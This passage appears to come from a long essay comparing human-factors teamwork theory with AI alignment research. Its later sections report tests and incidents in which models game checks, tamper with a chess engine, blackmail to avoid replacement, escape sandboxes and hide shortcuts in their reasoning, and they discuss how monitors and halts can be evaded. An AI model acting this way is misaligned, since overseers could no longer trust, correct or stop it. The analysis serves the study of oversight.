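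Klein and colleagues mainly wanted partners to be able to predict each other's actions, because they need this to coordinate. Shen and colleagues also want people to judge whether a system is behaving rationally and ethically, which requires more of both people and the system and is harder to test. For example, a bank clerk may learn exactly which applications a lending program will refuse, and plan her day accordingly, without knowing whether the refusals are fair. She will soon find out if her predictions are wrong, but she could misjudge the program's fairness for years.

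Directability has the closest counterpart in relational alignment. Shen and colleagues call for override protocols that let people halt or redirect an AI system, along with practice exercises and live displays that help them see when they should. Klein and colleagues had in mind adjustments to a particular task, such as telling an agent to copy more slowly. Shen and colleagues also want developers to keep updating systems as people's values change, so one user's correction could affect how the system treats everyone else.

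### Who has the last word?

The newer papers disagree about authority. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, Xu (2025) describes mutual trust and awareness between humans and AI but insists that people make the final decisions. Xu takes seriously the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's worry that describing humans and AI as teams could mislead designers into building systems that people cannot control.

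In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025), Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues describe an approach in which neither the human's nor the AI's proposals have authority. They consider one-way alignment "either insufficient or impossible" because AI systems already influence how people use language and make decisions. They tested their alternative with a naming game in which a person and a computer agent each had only part of the information about an object. One proposed a name, and the other accepted or rejected it.

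The agent accepted a name with probability

*r* = min(1, *P*(*c* | proposed name) / *P*(*c* | current name)),

where *c* is the category in which the agent has placed the object. If that category has a probability of 0.6 under the current name and 0.3 under the proposed one, the agent accepts half the time. It always accepts a name that fits at least as well as the current one. The agent thus gives way to its partner's proposals to the extent that its own evidence allows.

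Sixty-nine people played with this agent, one that accepted every name, or one that rejected every name. The human-agent pairs became better at categorising the objects. The evidence-weighing agent's final names also fitted the two partners' combined information significantly better than those of an agent that learned alone. However, Okumura and colleagues found no significant difference between it and the agent that always accepted. Their experiment therefore supports interaction more clearly than shared authority, and agreeing on names for objects is very different from agreeing on values.

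### When an intention is misread

*Alignment-Process-Outcome* (2026) divides alignment between collaborators into three levels. Suppose an editor asks an AI system to shorten a report. Contextual alignment means that they understand the request in the same context, for example if both have the printed version in mind. Radial alignment means that they agree on what counts as progress towards finishing. Angular alignment means that they agree on how to get there, such as whether to cut whole chapters or trim every paragraph. According to the paper, poor contextual alignment blocks effective interaction and prevents collaboration, while disagreement about progress makes the work stall or go backwards.

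Klein and colleagues would agree that partners need a shared context, but their cases suggest that partners can often carry on without it at first. The danger on the flight to Miami was that the captain and the controllers carried on smoothly after they had misunderstood each other. The newer framework is useful for sorting disagreements once the partners notice them, and the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown explains why some go unnoticed.

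Writing the goal down probably helps, but Lindley and colleagues point out that a machine-readable goal can still mean different things to different participants, or go out of date.

### Aims that form during the work

Klein and colleagues wanted agents to renegotiate goals when circumstances changed. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that preferences "emerge through interaction", and object that current methods imitate human behaviour from a fixed record of them. They propose studying how the behaviour of person and model develops together over a whole course of work, and looking for ways the two complement each other.

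The online shop's engineer already knew she wanted a safe copy of the payments, and a new deadline made her reconsider the order of the work. But someone planning a kitchen with an AI system may have no view about open shelves until the system draws some. The system's designer then has to ask how far the system created the preference it then satisfies. That question doesn't arise in goal negotiation as Klein and colleagues described it.

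Some decision aids leave no room for negotiation. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) argues that a person who delegates a choice to such a tool can only approve or dismiss the result. Helping people judge when they can trust the tool doesn't change this, because it only improves their decision about whether to delegate. Suppose a city asks an AI system where to build a fire station. If the system names a site, officials can only accept or reject it. The paper would have the system help earlier, for instance with structuring the decision or choosing a method. Officials could then discuss with it whether to minimise the average response time or the longest one, and which of its traffic forecasts are uncertain.

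Woods made nearly the same objection to expert systems in 1985, complaining that the user's job had shrunk to supplying data and filtering answers. This is the clearest anticipation in the comparison because both the diagnosis and the remedy match.

### What each side owes the other

The Basic Compact sets the same minimum for everyone. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) starts from a theory in which each kind of human relationship has its own combination of cooperative expectations. These may require or forbid an action, and may be strong or weak. A tutor, for example, should sometimes withhold an answer that a research assistant ought to give. The two accounts fit together quite well, because the Compact can set the minimum and the kind of relationship can determine the other obligations.

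Reciprocity is more of a problem, because the Compact is an agreement and needs parties who can be held to it. In bidirectional alignment, people learn about the AI system and adjust to it, but they don't promise it anything. Choudhuri and colleagues note that people can take ownership of work, answer for it and repair a damaged relationship, while AI may not bear these obligations. They interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed another 1,534, about half of whom rated the qualities of a human co-worker and half those of an AI. The employees disagreed over whether AI should own outcomes. A coding agent can satisfy part of the Compact by reporting that it has lost 300 payments, but its employer cannot discipline it and the customers cannot sue it.

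### Influence or resemblance?

The team-player requirements have influenced research into how people work with AI. Attig and colleagues built their cooperativity questionnaire on joint activity theory. Choudhuri and colleagues drew on the ten challenges and Johnson's three requirements to define "cooperativeness" as a quality of co-workers. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test for systems that combine people with language-model agents, cites both of Klein and colleagues' texts. The citations show that its researchers knew the work, but not how much they took from it.

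For bidirectional alignment, the evidence points the other way. None of the 243 references listed by Shen and colleagues is by Klein, Hollnagel or Woods. This is partly because their search covered recent computing conferences and not the human factors journals where much of the older work appeared. Still, they cite older writing elsewhere, including a 1960 article by Norbert Wiener. Some later papers do acknowledge human factors research. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) presents its programme as a complement to it, and Okumura and colleagues discuss earlier work on common ground and human-machine teams. Neither acknowledgement shows that a particular idea came from the ten challenges.

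The resemblance may be partly due to Wiener. In the passage that Shen and colleagues quote, he warns that if we use "a mechanical agency with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want. Alignment researchers took up the question of purpose, while Hollnagel and Woods, who borrowed from the cybernetics Wiener founded, worked on control. Researchers in the two fields could have arrived at similar advice without reading each other's work, because they shared an intellectual ancestor and dealt with similar machines.

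### What the older requirements leave out

The requirements describe how partners should pursue and renegotiate a goal, but they include no test of whether the goal is good. A landlord and an AI agent could meet all ten challenges while illegally screening out tenants, as long as they agreed on the goal, kept each other informed and redirected each other whenever a tenant complained. Klein and colleagues had little need to test the goal itself, because everyone in a cockpit agrees that the aircraft should land safely.

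Shen and colleagues raise the question but don't settle it. They want AI to reflect the values of many different groups, and they warn that systems trained on people's preferences may favour the majority. They compiled 69 examples of human values and found that some, including loyalty and protecting the environment, had not been studied in any of the papers they reviewed.

The rejected tenants are also missing from the requirements. An analyst of joint cognitive systems could widen the boundary to include them, but they would still not be partners, and the requirements cover only what partners need from one another. Shen and colleagues explicitly include people who never use an AI system but whom it may affect. Choudhuri and colleagues look at a milder case, the co-worker who receives AI-supported work. They cite a study in which workers didn't tell clients they had used AI because they assumed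 the clients could tell, although the clients wanted to be told. But other studies found that when people admit to using AI, their colleagues trust them less or think them less competent.

Slow change in users is the remaining gap. Cognitive systems engineers studied how skills fade over years of monitoring, which worried Bainbridge, but they paid much less attention to changes in what people care about. Attig and colleagues find joint activity theory best suited to a single sequence of tasks, and for lasting relationships they turn to a theory of how cooperation evolves. The paper on socioaffective alignment covers lasting relationships between people and AI systems, including friendship and love. It proposes judging a system by its continuing influence on a user's psychology and behaviour, including whether the relationship supports the user's autonomy, competence and ties to others. Developers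 of chatbots that people confide in every evening have to consider these effects, which cockpit designers could reasonably ignore.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, covers several of these gaps. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026, based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. OpenAI wants models to understand people's intentions and values beyond their specific instructions, so that they can use good judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. An instruction is ordinarily the clearest signal of what someone values, but a model should not assume it expresses everything they want.

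Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Spec now explains how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people intend. Klein and colleagues' route planner lacked this kind of understanding. Models should also strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves and attend to the circumstances of those their work affects, so the Spec covers slow change and outsiders too. A new section on oversight resembles directability. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that models should stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

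The Spec is much less like a Basic Compact. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits both have set. The model may have to work out what its user wants, but it isn't a party to an agreement among equals.

Reading intentions into instructions also carries the risk the A320's designers took when they guessed why pilots change runways. A language model can guess far better, and it can ask. But suppose a man asks for help with a resignation letter, and the model remembers that last month he hoped to stay in his job. If it writes a half-hearted letter, he may never learn that it acted on a guess about his wishes, whereas a mistake from taking his request literally would be plain to him.

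Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases. He thought the old version was solid and finds the new one similar in philosophy and in practice. The Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it.

### Judging the system alone

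The Spec places demands on the model but none on the user. Some people would say this is right because a system is aligned if it behaves well and has acceptable aims, and how well a particular person gets on with it is a separate matter. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a similar, common concept, which counts an AI system as aligned if it dependably does what its users ask. That concept covers only behavior, so anyone who also cares about a system's aims has to examine more than its behavior.

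Judging the system alone lets a developer run many of the tests before release and apply one standard to every user. It also keeps responsibility with the developer. If alignment is a property of the relation between system and user, a company whose product misleads people can blame them for failing to adapt, much as manufacturers once blamed pilots for misusing automation.

A deeper difficulty with making alignment a matter of mutual fit is that a system can improve the fit by changing the person. A news service, for example, could gradually give a reader a taste for angrier stories and then supply them. The two would have adapted to each other, the reader would report being satisfied, and the data would indicate the same. The socioaffective paper can explain what is wrong, since the service may be undermining the reader's autonomy. But this explanation treats autonomy as a standard that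 the relation has to meet and that comes from outside it.

The nursing experiment is the best evidence against judging a system apart from its users. A test of the algorithm alone would have revealed its wrong predictions, but not that they displaced the nurses' own good judgement. Defenders of the system-only view could reply that "conduct" includes a system's effects on its users. Both views would then require similar tests, but they would still differ on whether people need to adapt before a system counts as aligned.

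## Did the authors assume that machines have no goals of their own?

The founders of cognitive systems engineering rarely discussed machines with goals of their own, meaning aims that a machine's partners did not set and that can conflict with theirs. One example is a news service that slowly gives its readers a taste for anger, an aim the readers didn't choose. The autopilots and flight computers that the founders described caused trouble because they worked silently, applied a rule too rigidly or could not detect what the pilots intended. These examples could suggest that the founders assumed machines have no goals of their own.

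That reading mixes up three claims:

- Machines have no goals.
- Machines have goals, but people assign them.
- A machine's signals about its goals are sincere, which means that they match the goals it acts on.

Hollnagel, Woods and their colleagues did not hold that machines have no goals, and several of their requirements make sense only if machines have them. They generally assumed that people assign a machine's goals and that its signals about those goals are sincere. They seem not to have argued for either assumption, although one remark about malicious agents shows they knew that a machine might not cooperate.

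### Purposes, real or "as if"

The best evidence that the founders denied machines goals is on Hollnagel's web page about the field, where he writes that it makes practical sense to describe cognitive systems "as if they have a purpose or goal". The words "as if" can imply that the systems don't really have one. A thermostat behaves as if it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but hardly anyone thinks it wants anything.

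But Hollnagel uses the phrase for every cognitive system, people included, so if "as if" meant that machines have no goals, it would also mean that people have none. He more likely meant to leave open what a purpose ultimately is, since he adds that an analyst must understand how a system's purpose organises and controls what it does. The early definition of a cognitive system went further by making the pursuit of goals part of intelligent action.

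Hollnagel also writes that the purpose of a joint system is in practice often identical to that of its human part. For example, a pilot and an autopilot are heading for Miami because the pilot intends to go there. This comes closer to treating machines as having no purposes that count, but the words "in practice" and "often" make it an observation about the systems he had studied. He names organisations as an exception, since they may have purposes that don't depend on the people in them. An airline can pursue punctual departures even when none of its staff cares about punctuality for its own sake. Hollnagel therefore accepted that something other than a person can have its own purposes, though he didn't extend the exception to machines.

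He and Woods also knew that a machine could work against its user. In a passage that Bade quotes from their 2005 book, they complain that "user-friendly" systems with a few fixed choices serve the designer's purposes rather than the operator's. Similarly, the flight computer that deleted the altitude limits followed its designers' rule about runway changes when the pilot wanted something else. In both cases, someone other than the user assigned the machine's goal. Knowing that people assign a machine's goals is therefore only mildly reassuring to its user, who also needs to know who those people are.

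### The unwilling agent and the malicious one

The requirements for team players presuppose that machines have goals, since an agent must accept the joint goals and be able to explain and change its own. Klein and colleagues also want partners to know how committed each of them is to the team's success.

However, they seem to have expected people to supply the agent's goals. They write that agents should be "readily re-programmable", which nobody would ask of a human colleague. This makes negotiation unequal, because the agent can explain the drawbacks of changing a plan, but people who dislike its position can rewrite its goals.

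Klein and colleagues describe programs that already coordinated through "computational analogues" of the Basic Compact, using a formal model of the team's shared intentions. In such a program, accepting a goal could mean little more than storing it and acting on it.

It is harder to explain away the requirement that an agent signal when it is "unable or unwilling" to participate fully. An agent that is able to help but unwilling presumably has some other priority, but that priority may come from other people. For example, if a hospital pharmacy has told a delivery robot to take urgent medicines first, the robot may refuse a nurse's request to fetch blankets. The robot's goal conflicts with the nurse's, but the pharmacy gave it that goal.

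Klein and colleagues go further when they mention malicious agents in the passage on policies, the rules that a separate mechanism enforces on an agent. They write that "malicious and buggy agents can no more exempt themselves" from these rules than benevolent and well-specified ones can. These paired adjectives distinguish bad aims from bad workmanship, since a malicious agent may be doing exactly what it is trying to do, while a buggy one fails to do what its designer wanted.

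Klein and colleagues don't explain where the malice would come from. In 2004 the obvious source was a hostile programmer, which would have been a natural concern for the US Army Research Laboratory, one of the chapter's sponsors. A hostile programmer's agent would still have assigned goals, though they wouldn't come from its partners. The same policies would also bind an agent that had developed a harmful aim on its own, because they work from outside the agent, whatever the source of its aim. But nothing in the passage suggests that Klein and colleagues had such an agent in mind. Elsewhere they nearly always treat the agent as a well-meaning partner that communicates badly.

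Policies can limit what a malicious agent does, but they don't reveal that it is malicious. People would have to learn that from its behaviour or its signals, and Klein and colleagues assume that signals are sent in good faith. They ask whether an agent can signal its goals and difficulties, whether it picks a good moment, and whether people notice and understand, but not whether the signal might be false.

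The closest the authors come to discussing a partner with hidden goals is their account of people who abandon a joint activity without telling anyone. Those people mislead their partners only by staying silent, so a direct question would usually expose them, but it would not expose a partner who claims to be still committed while working toward something else.

The assumption of sincerity was reasonable at the time. A flight computer could mislead a crew through a bad sensor or a poor display. But it had no representation of what the pilots believed, so it could not choose what to display to keep them from stepping in.

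### What each idea depends on

The field's main ideas depend on these claims to very different degrees:

| Idea | Must the machine have goals? | Must people assign them? | Must its signals be sincere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing people and machine as one system | No, "as if" is enough | No | No |
| Taking the human's purpose as the system's purpose | No | Yes, if it has any | No |
| Basic Compact | Yes | No, but it must accept the joint ones | Yes |
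| Goal negotiation | Yes | No, but people must be able to change them | Yes |
| Revealing status and intentions | Yes, for intentions | No | Yes, unless people can check |
| Policies enforced from outside | No | No | No |

The joint cognitive system is still a useful unit of analysis even if a machine has aims that nobody gave it. Analysts already study people and machines that work badly together, and conflicting aims are one more cause of this. They would only have to stop assuming that the human part supplies the whole system's purpose.

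Policies come out best in the table, but they still rest on the assumption that the agent cannot disable or get around whatever enforces them.

Sincerity is also different from accuracy. If a coding agent miscounts and reports that it has copied all 40 million payments, the report is sincere but wrong. The engineer can catch both mistakes and lies by counting the payments in both tables. A display that draws directly on the process therefore depends less on the agent's good faith than one that repeats the agent's own account. Intentions are much harder to check this way, so insincere signals would most undermine the requirement to reveal intentions.

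### Clancey's personal projects

William Clancey, a NASA computer scientist, preferred to call software agents "assistants" because they lack consciousness. He gave his full argument in *Roles for Agent Assistants in Field Science* (2004), where he complained that a colleague's database for helping scientists listed both "Robotic Agent" and "Person" under "All Persons".

Clancey based the distinction on recordings of scientists at Haughton Crater in the Canadian Arctic. On a lake there, a biologist took samples while a colleague paddled the boat, held it steady and pointed out things to collect. The colleague was highly educated, but he had no research of his own on that lake, so Clancey called him an assistant.

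Another time, the biologist spent forty minutes on a ridge with a geologist who was studying the crater. The geologist identified rocks for him and explained how the meteor impact had changed them. When they found one the biologist wanted to take back and crack open, the geologist said, "Actually I wouldn't mind that myself." The biologist replied that he only wanted a photograph.

For Clancey, this refusal proved that the geologist was carrying out a personal project, meaning work that is part of who someone is and wants to become and that, unlike a job or a task, cannot come from somebody else. He reasoned that a machine without a sense of self cannot have a personal project, and therefore cannot have the joint project that collaboration requires. Collaborators also have to be sensitive to each other's projects, as the biologist was when he checked that the geologist had enough sample bags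 left for his own needs.

This standard excludes many people as well as machines. Clancey denied that house cleaners collaborate with homeowners, or that he could collaborate with his doctor. His model for a software assistant was the astronaut in Houston who logged sample numbers for the Apollo 17 crew, warned them about the time and told them where to find new bags. He thought drivers in a convoy only coordinate or, at most, cooperate. Klein and colleagues use a convoy to explain the Basic Compact, so much of what they call joint activity is not collaboration in Clancey's sense.

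Klein and colleagues conceded most of the factual point in their reply. They wrote that few researchers would disagree that people currently interact with machines very differently from how they work with one another. But they said that in research on people and software agents, some researchers study teamwork itself, while others use it as an analogy to guide engineering. The analogy can be useful even if no machine is really a teammate. For example, a designer who asks what a good copilot would do as the wings ice up will probably think of having the autopilot report its growing effort.

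Clancey worried that designers who start by imagining a superhuman teammate will build it, adjust it, and then train people to cope with the problems it creates. He preferred to start with what people already do, which led him to modest tools for logging samples and tracking routes. Klein and colleagues also drew on field studies, so their methods were similar to his.

Their reply works well for the requirements on predictability and signals, which apply to an assistant as much as to a teammate, but less well for accepting goals. In a human team, a colleague who says "I'm in" usually means it, and can feel ashamed or lose his reputation if he doesn't. An engineer can program an agent to send the same message without giving it any commitment to the goal. The team analogy then encourages people to rely on a commitment the agent doesn't have.

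Clancey also remarked that machines were far from being able to decide independently to withdraw from a project, and asked why anyone would want to create one that could. Perhaps nobody would do so on purpose, but a machine can have an aim that conflicts with its partner's without having a self. A robot trained to maximise the number of rocks in its own container might refuse to hand one over, much as the geologist did, without having any ambition or career. Clancey didn't claim that a machine will stick to the job people gave it, and his argument doesn't establish this even if it is right about consciousness.

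### Teammates or tools?

More recent critics have focused less on what machines lack than on what the language of teamwork hides. Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, points out that collaborating means labouring together, and asks who does the machine's share of the labour. With ordinary software, the programmer gets paid and credited for the program, and the user for what she makes with it. Most AI systems also depend on people who label examples for the system to learn from, and those people get little pay or credit.

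Sarkar cites a *Time* magazine investigation into Kenyan workers paid less than two dollars an hour to work on ChatGPT's filters for toxic text. The work left many of them with lasting mental health problems. He also cites interviews in which AI developers called their data labellers "lazy" and "corrupt", although the labellers included health workers and farmers labelling examples from their own areas of expertise. If a machine largely reproduces these people's judgements, praising it as a collaborator gives it credit that belongs to them.

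He compares this with the story of Antoine, an enslaved gardener in nineteenth-century Louisiana who worked out how to graft pecan trees, which made large-scale production possible. A later owner of the plantation exhibited the nuts in 1876 and won an award for them. The comparison is deliberately provocative, and the labour arrangements are very different, but it shows how someone can profit from skilled work after its source is no longer visible.

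Sarkar concludes that calling AI a tool or an instrument is more accurate and fairer. This would stop people from crediting the machine, but it wouldn't necessarily lead them to credit the labellers. His own description of ordinary tools mentions only a maker and a user, so the word "tool" could hide the labellers just as well. Naming them and paying them properly would do more. His charge doesn't depend on whether machines have goals, because a machine with its own goals could still owe its skill to underpaid people.

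Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson are more concerned with whose purposes the machine serves. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), they argue that talk of collaboration implies partners of similar status, able to act intentionally or bear responsibility in comparable ways. They describe the machine's position as heteronomy, meaning that others set its ends. A machine may have considerable freedom in how it pursues an end, but at least one human has always chosen that end, and that person's interests may differ from the user's. They expect that most people's employers will own their AI "co-workers".

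Suppose a warehouse gives its staff an AI assistant for planning shifts, and the manager has set it to keep overtime pay low. A worker who thinks of it as a teammate may tell it she badly needs the extra hours and expect it to take her side. She would be better off knowing who chose its goal. Calling it a tool might also mislead her, because people usually expect a tool to serve whoever is using it.

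Evans and colleagues say more explicitly than the founders of cognitive systems engineering did that humans assign machines their goals, and the word "always" makes their claim a strong one. Developers choose how to train a system, but they could end up with one that pursues something they didn't intend. A human would still be responsible for that system, but it would be misleading to say that person chose its goals.

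The dispute continues. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) defines AI as a "techno-social relationship" that involves outsourcing to machines. It objects to taking human performance as the benchmark for machines, and to psychological studies that put people and machines on an equal footing. Cognitive systems engineers also made the relation between people and machines their unit of study, but they were willing to describe both with the same concepts.

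In 2026, Choudhuri and colleagues still described it as contested whether a machine that meets the team-player requirements is a teammate. They avoided the question much as Hollnagel had. They used "co-worker" to mean a practical role in work that people and AI share, and worded their survey questions to apply to either a person or an AI without attributing an inner state. The Microsoft employees they surveyed disagreed about whether an AI should take initiative.

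Many of the employees nevertheless expected the person sending AI-supported work to take responsibility for it. When Choudhuri and colleagues asked about sharing such work, 64 per cent of respondents said that people should read and check it first, and 22 per cent said that they should understand it well enough to explain it and answer for it. Twelve per cent wanted colleagues to say that they had used AI and how much it had contributed. One respondent suggested listing the AI as a co-author, while others thought its use too ordinary to mention. So people can give a machine some credit for the work and still hold its user responsible for mistakes.

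The name people give a machine also doesn't determine how they will respond to it. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which some workers saw an AI system's monitoring as useful support for the team, while others rejected it as supervision. Their reactions depended on relationships within the organisation. Workers monitored this way have good reason to ask who sees what the system records and what they will use it for.

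## What happens to the requirements if a machine's aims differ from its partners'?

The ten challenges describe a machine that may communicate badly but does not work against its partners. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and independent researchers reported many cases in which a model worked towards something its users did not want, such as a high score for a task it had not really done. Much of this evidence comes from tests designed to elicit such behaviour, so the rates do not show how often it happens in ordinary work.

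### Evidence from tests and accidents

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. Ward (2026) recounts in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 never won by playing chess, but tampered with the game's software in 88 per cent of its runs. The earlier o1-preview attempted this in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

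Anthropic tests its models on impossible tasks, where a model can either admit failure or game the check. In one version researchers also tell the model not to game it. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates of gaming:

| Impossible task | Model | No warning | Told not to game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
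| Coding problems | Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen and menus | Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer's screen and menus | Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview gamed less than the older model and responded better to the warning. Opus 4.6 gamed the on-screen tasks more often after the warning, though a difference of that size could be chance if the test was small.

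The best-known test of resistance to correction is more contrived. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test set in a fictional company that was about to replace the model. The model had access to emails revealing that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In 84 per cent of runs it tried to blackmail him, even when the emails stated that its replacement shared its values. The researchers had limited its options to blackmail or accepting replacement. When it had other options, it tended to prefer milder ones, such as pleading with decision-makers.

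In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that Google's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

The accidents of 2026 affected real systems, so they are harder to dismiss as products of an artificial set-up. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes cybersecurity tests in which the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, but nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

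In three similar incidents, Anthropic's models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorised access to real computers. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task".

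### Are these goals?

Researchers disagree about whether "goals" is the right word for this behavior. Ward thinks nothing malfunctioned in the chess test, because the models pursued the objective they were given and the researchers had failed to rule out one way of reaching it. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argued that the company's model lacked consistent dangerous goals, and separately considered whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence. The summary of Mythos Preview likewise reports no sign of "unexpected coherent goals". A model can game one test and behave well in the next without any lasting goal driving either behavior.

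However, gaming doesn't look like a mere habit either. *Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's gaming varied with its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability and whether it would get points for partial success. The paper also concluded that the models it studied were not simply following instructions.

A machine needs a goal only in a modest sense to cause trouble for a human partner. If an agent works to pass a check while its user wants working software, their aims differ, even if the agent's aim lasts only as long as the task. A short-lived aim is a smaller threat than a lasting one, because an agent that games a test has no obvious reason to protect a plan for months. None of these results demonstrates such a plan, but they do show that behaviour can change with oversight, which is enough to weaken several of the requirements.

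### Predictability when nobody is checking

People usually predict a partner's behaviour from its record. Suppose an engineer at an online shop has checked 1,000 pieces of her coding agent's work and found no gaming. If the agent games each piece with the same probability *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 0.3 per cent. She could therefore be fairly confident that the agent games no more than three pieces in a thousand.

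That calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not she checks. If it games the task only when it expects no check, she can infer almost nothing from her 1,000 clean results about the work she didn't examine. The agent may also behave differently when the stakes change. It may report every minor fault but not one that would cause her to cancel the whole job, and she will have few earlier cases of that kind to learn from.

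Klein and colleagues expected capable agents to be hard to predict. Conflicting aims add a different difficulty, because the agent's behaviour may depend on what it expects its partner to notice. Simplifying the agent's interface or giving the partner more experience with it won't necessarily help.

Random checks help more, as long as she chooses them after the agent has finished. Suppose it has copied the shop's payments in 8,000 batches and mishandled 40 of them. Checking 80 batches at random gives her about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one bad batch, and checking 600 gives her about a 96 per cent chance. At ten seconds a batch, the larger sample would take her an hour and 40 minutes. This is new coordination work that she would not have to do with a partner whose reports she could trust.

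### Observability and the penalty on reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to meet Klein and colleagues' requirement that agents reveal their intentions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how easily training can spoil this. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well as its work.

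The model learned to mention shortcuts less often but kept taking them. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), hacking-related language became 61 per cent less frequent over the run, while features of the model's solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change.

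Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of the run and 126 at the end, matching the 26 per cent rise. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A supervisor who monitored the run by searching for telltale words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

People also tend to stop reporting mistakes if they are punished for doing so, which is why many airlines let pilots report their own errors without penalty. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google, similarly, does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This policy removes one source of pressure on the reasoning but doesn't guarantee that it is complete. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has said that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next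 Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Models may also write down less of their reasoning as they improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey leads work at Anthropic on reading a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between receiving a request and producing an answer. The team has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely but easier to translate some of the activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this. In December 2026 the team judged the tools useful for monitoring but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

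The method is promising for observability because it depends less on what the agent reports about itself. In the icing aircraft, the crew would have benefited from a gauge of the autopilot's effort, whatever the autopilot reported. But a translation of internal activity is less direct than a gauge. A supervisor who reads a translated "thought" depends on an interpretation, much as Hollnagel and Woods's reactor operator does, so she needs other evidence that the translation is right.

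### Directability without consent

An agent that shares its partner's aims has little reason to resist a change of direction, but one set on finishing may treat an instruction to pause as an obstacle. In Anthropic's impossible tasks, telling a model not to game the check usually reduced gaming but never eliminated it. An instruction takes effect only if the agent decides to follow it, so it offers the least protection when the agent's decisions are the problem.

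For this reason, at least some control has to work without the agent's cooperation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for research, use by the company's staff and release to the public. During research, training takes place without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a central system can also stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The system acts on the computing job, so it doesn't depend on the model complying.

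Thirty-five seconds is quick for a large organisation but fairly slow for a machine. At two seconds a batch, the shop's agent could copy another 17 batches, or 85,000 payments, before it stopped, and it could delete the old table with a single command. A halt therefore works for harm that builds up over time, while an irreversible action needs a block or an approval beforehand. The delay also starts only when someone orders the halt, so a quick halt helps little if people take an hour to notice that something is wrong.

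Even an instant halt would meet only part of the requirement, because people also need to redirect the agent, and that depends on its cooperation. If the engineer tells it to leave the refunds until tomorrow, it must work out which other steps have to change and then change them. People can't force an unwilling agent to do this well, even if they can stop it.

### When one partner knows about the gap

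Nobody is hiding anything in the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown, where one person mistakes another's silence for knowledge. With an agent whose aims differ, the breakdown could go like this:

1. The engineer believes that the agent has copied every payment.
2. The agent has a record of 300 payments it could not convert, and it has evidence that she doesn't know about them.
3. It leaves them out of its report, because mentioning them would delay the end of the task.
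4. She takes the absence of a warning as confirmation and approves deletion of the old table.

She ends up in the same position as the captain on the flight to Miami. A direct question would probably have saved him, but it may not help her, because the agent may say it has copied everything even if it hasn't.

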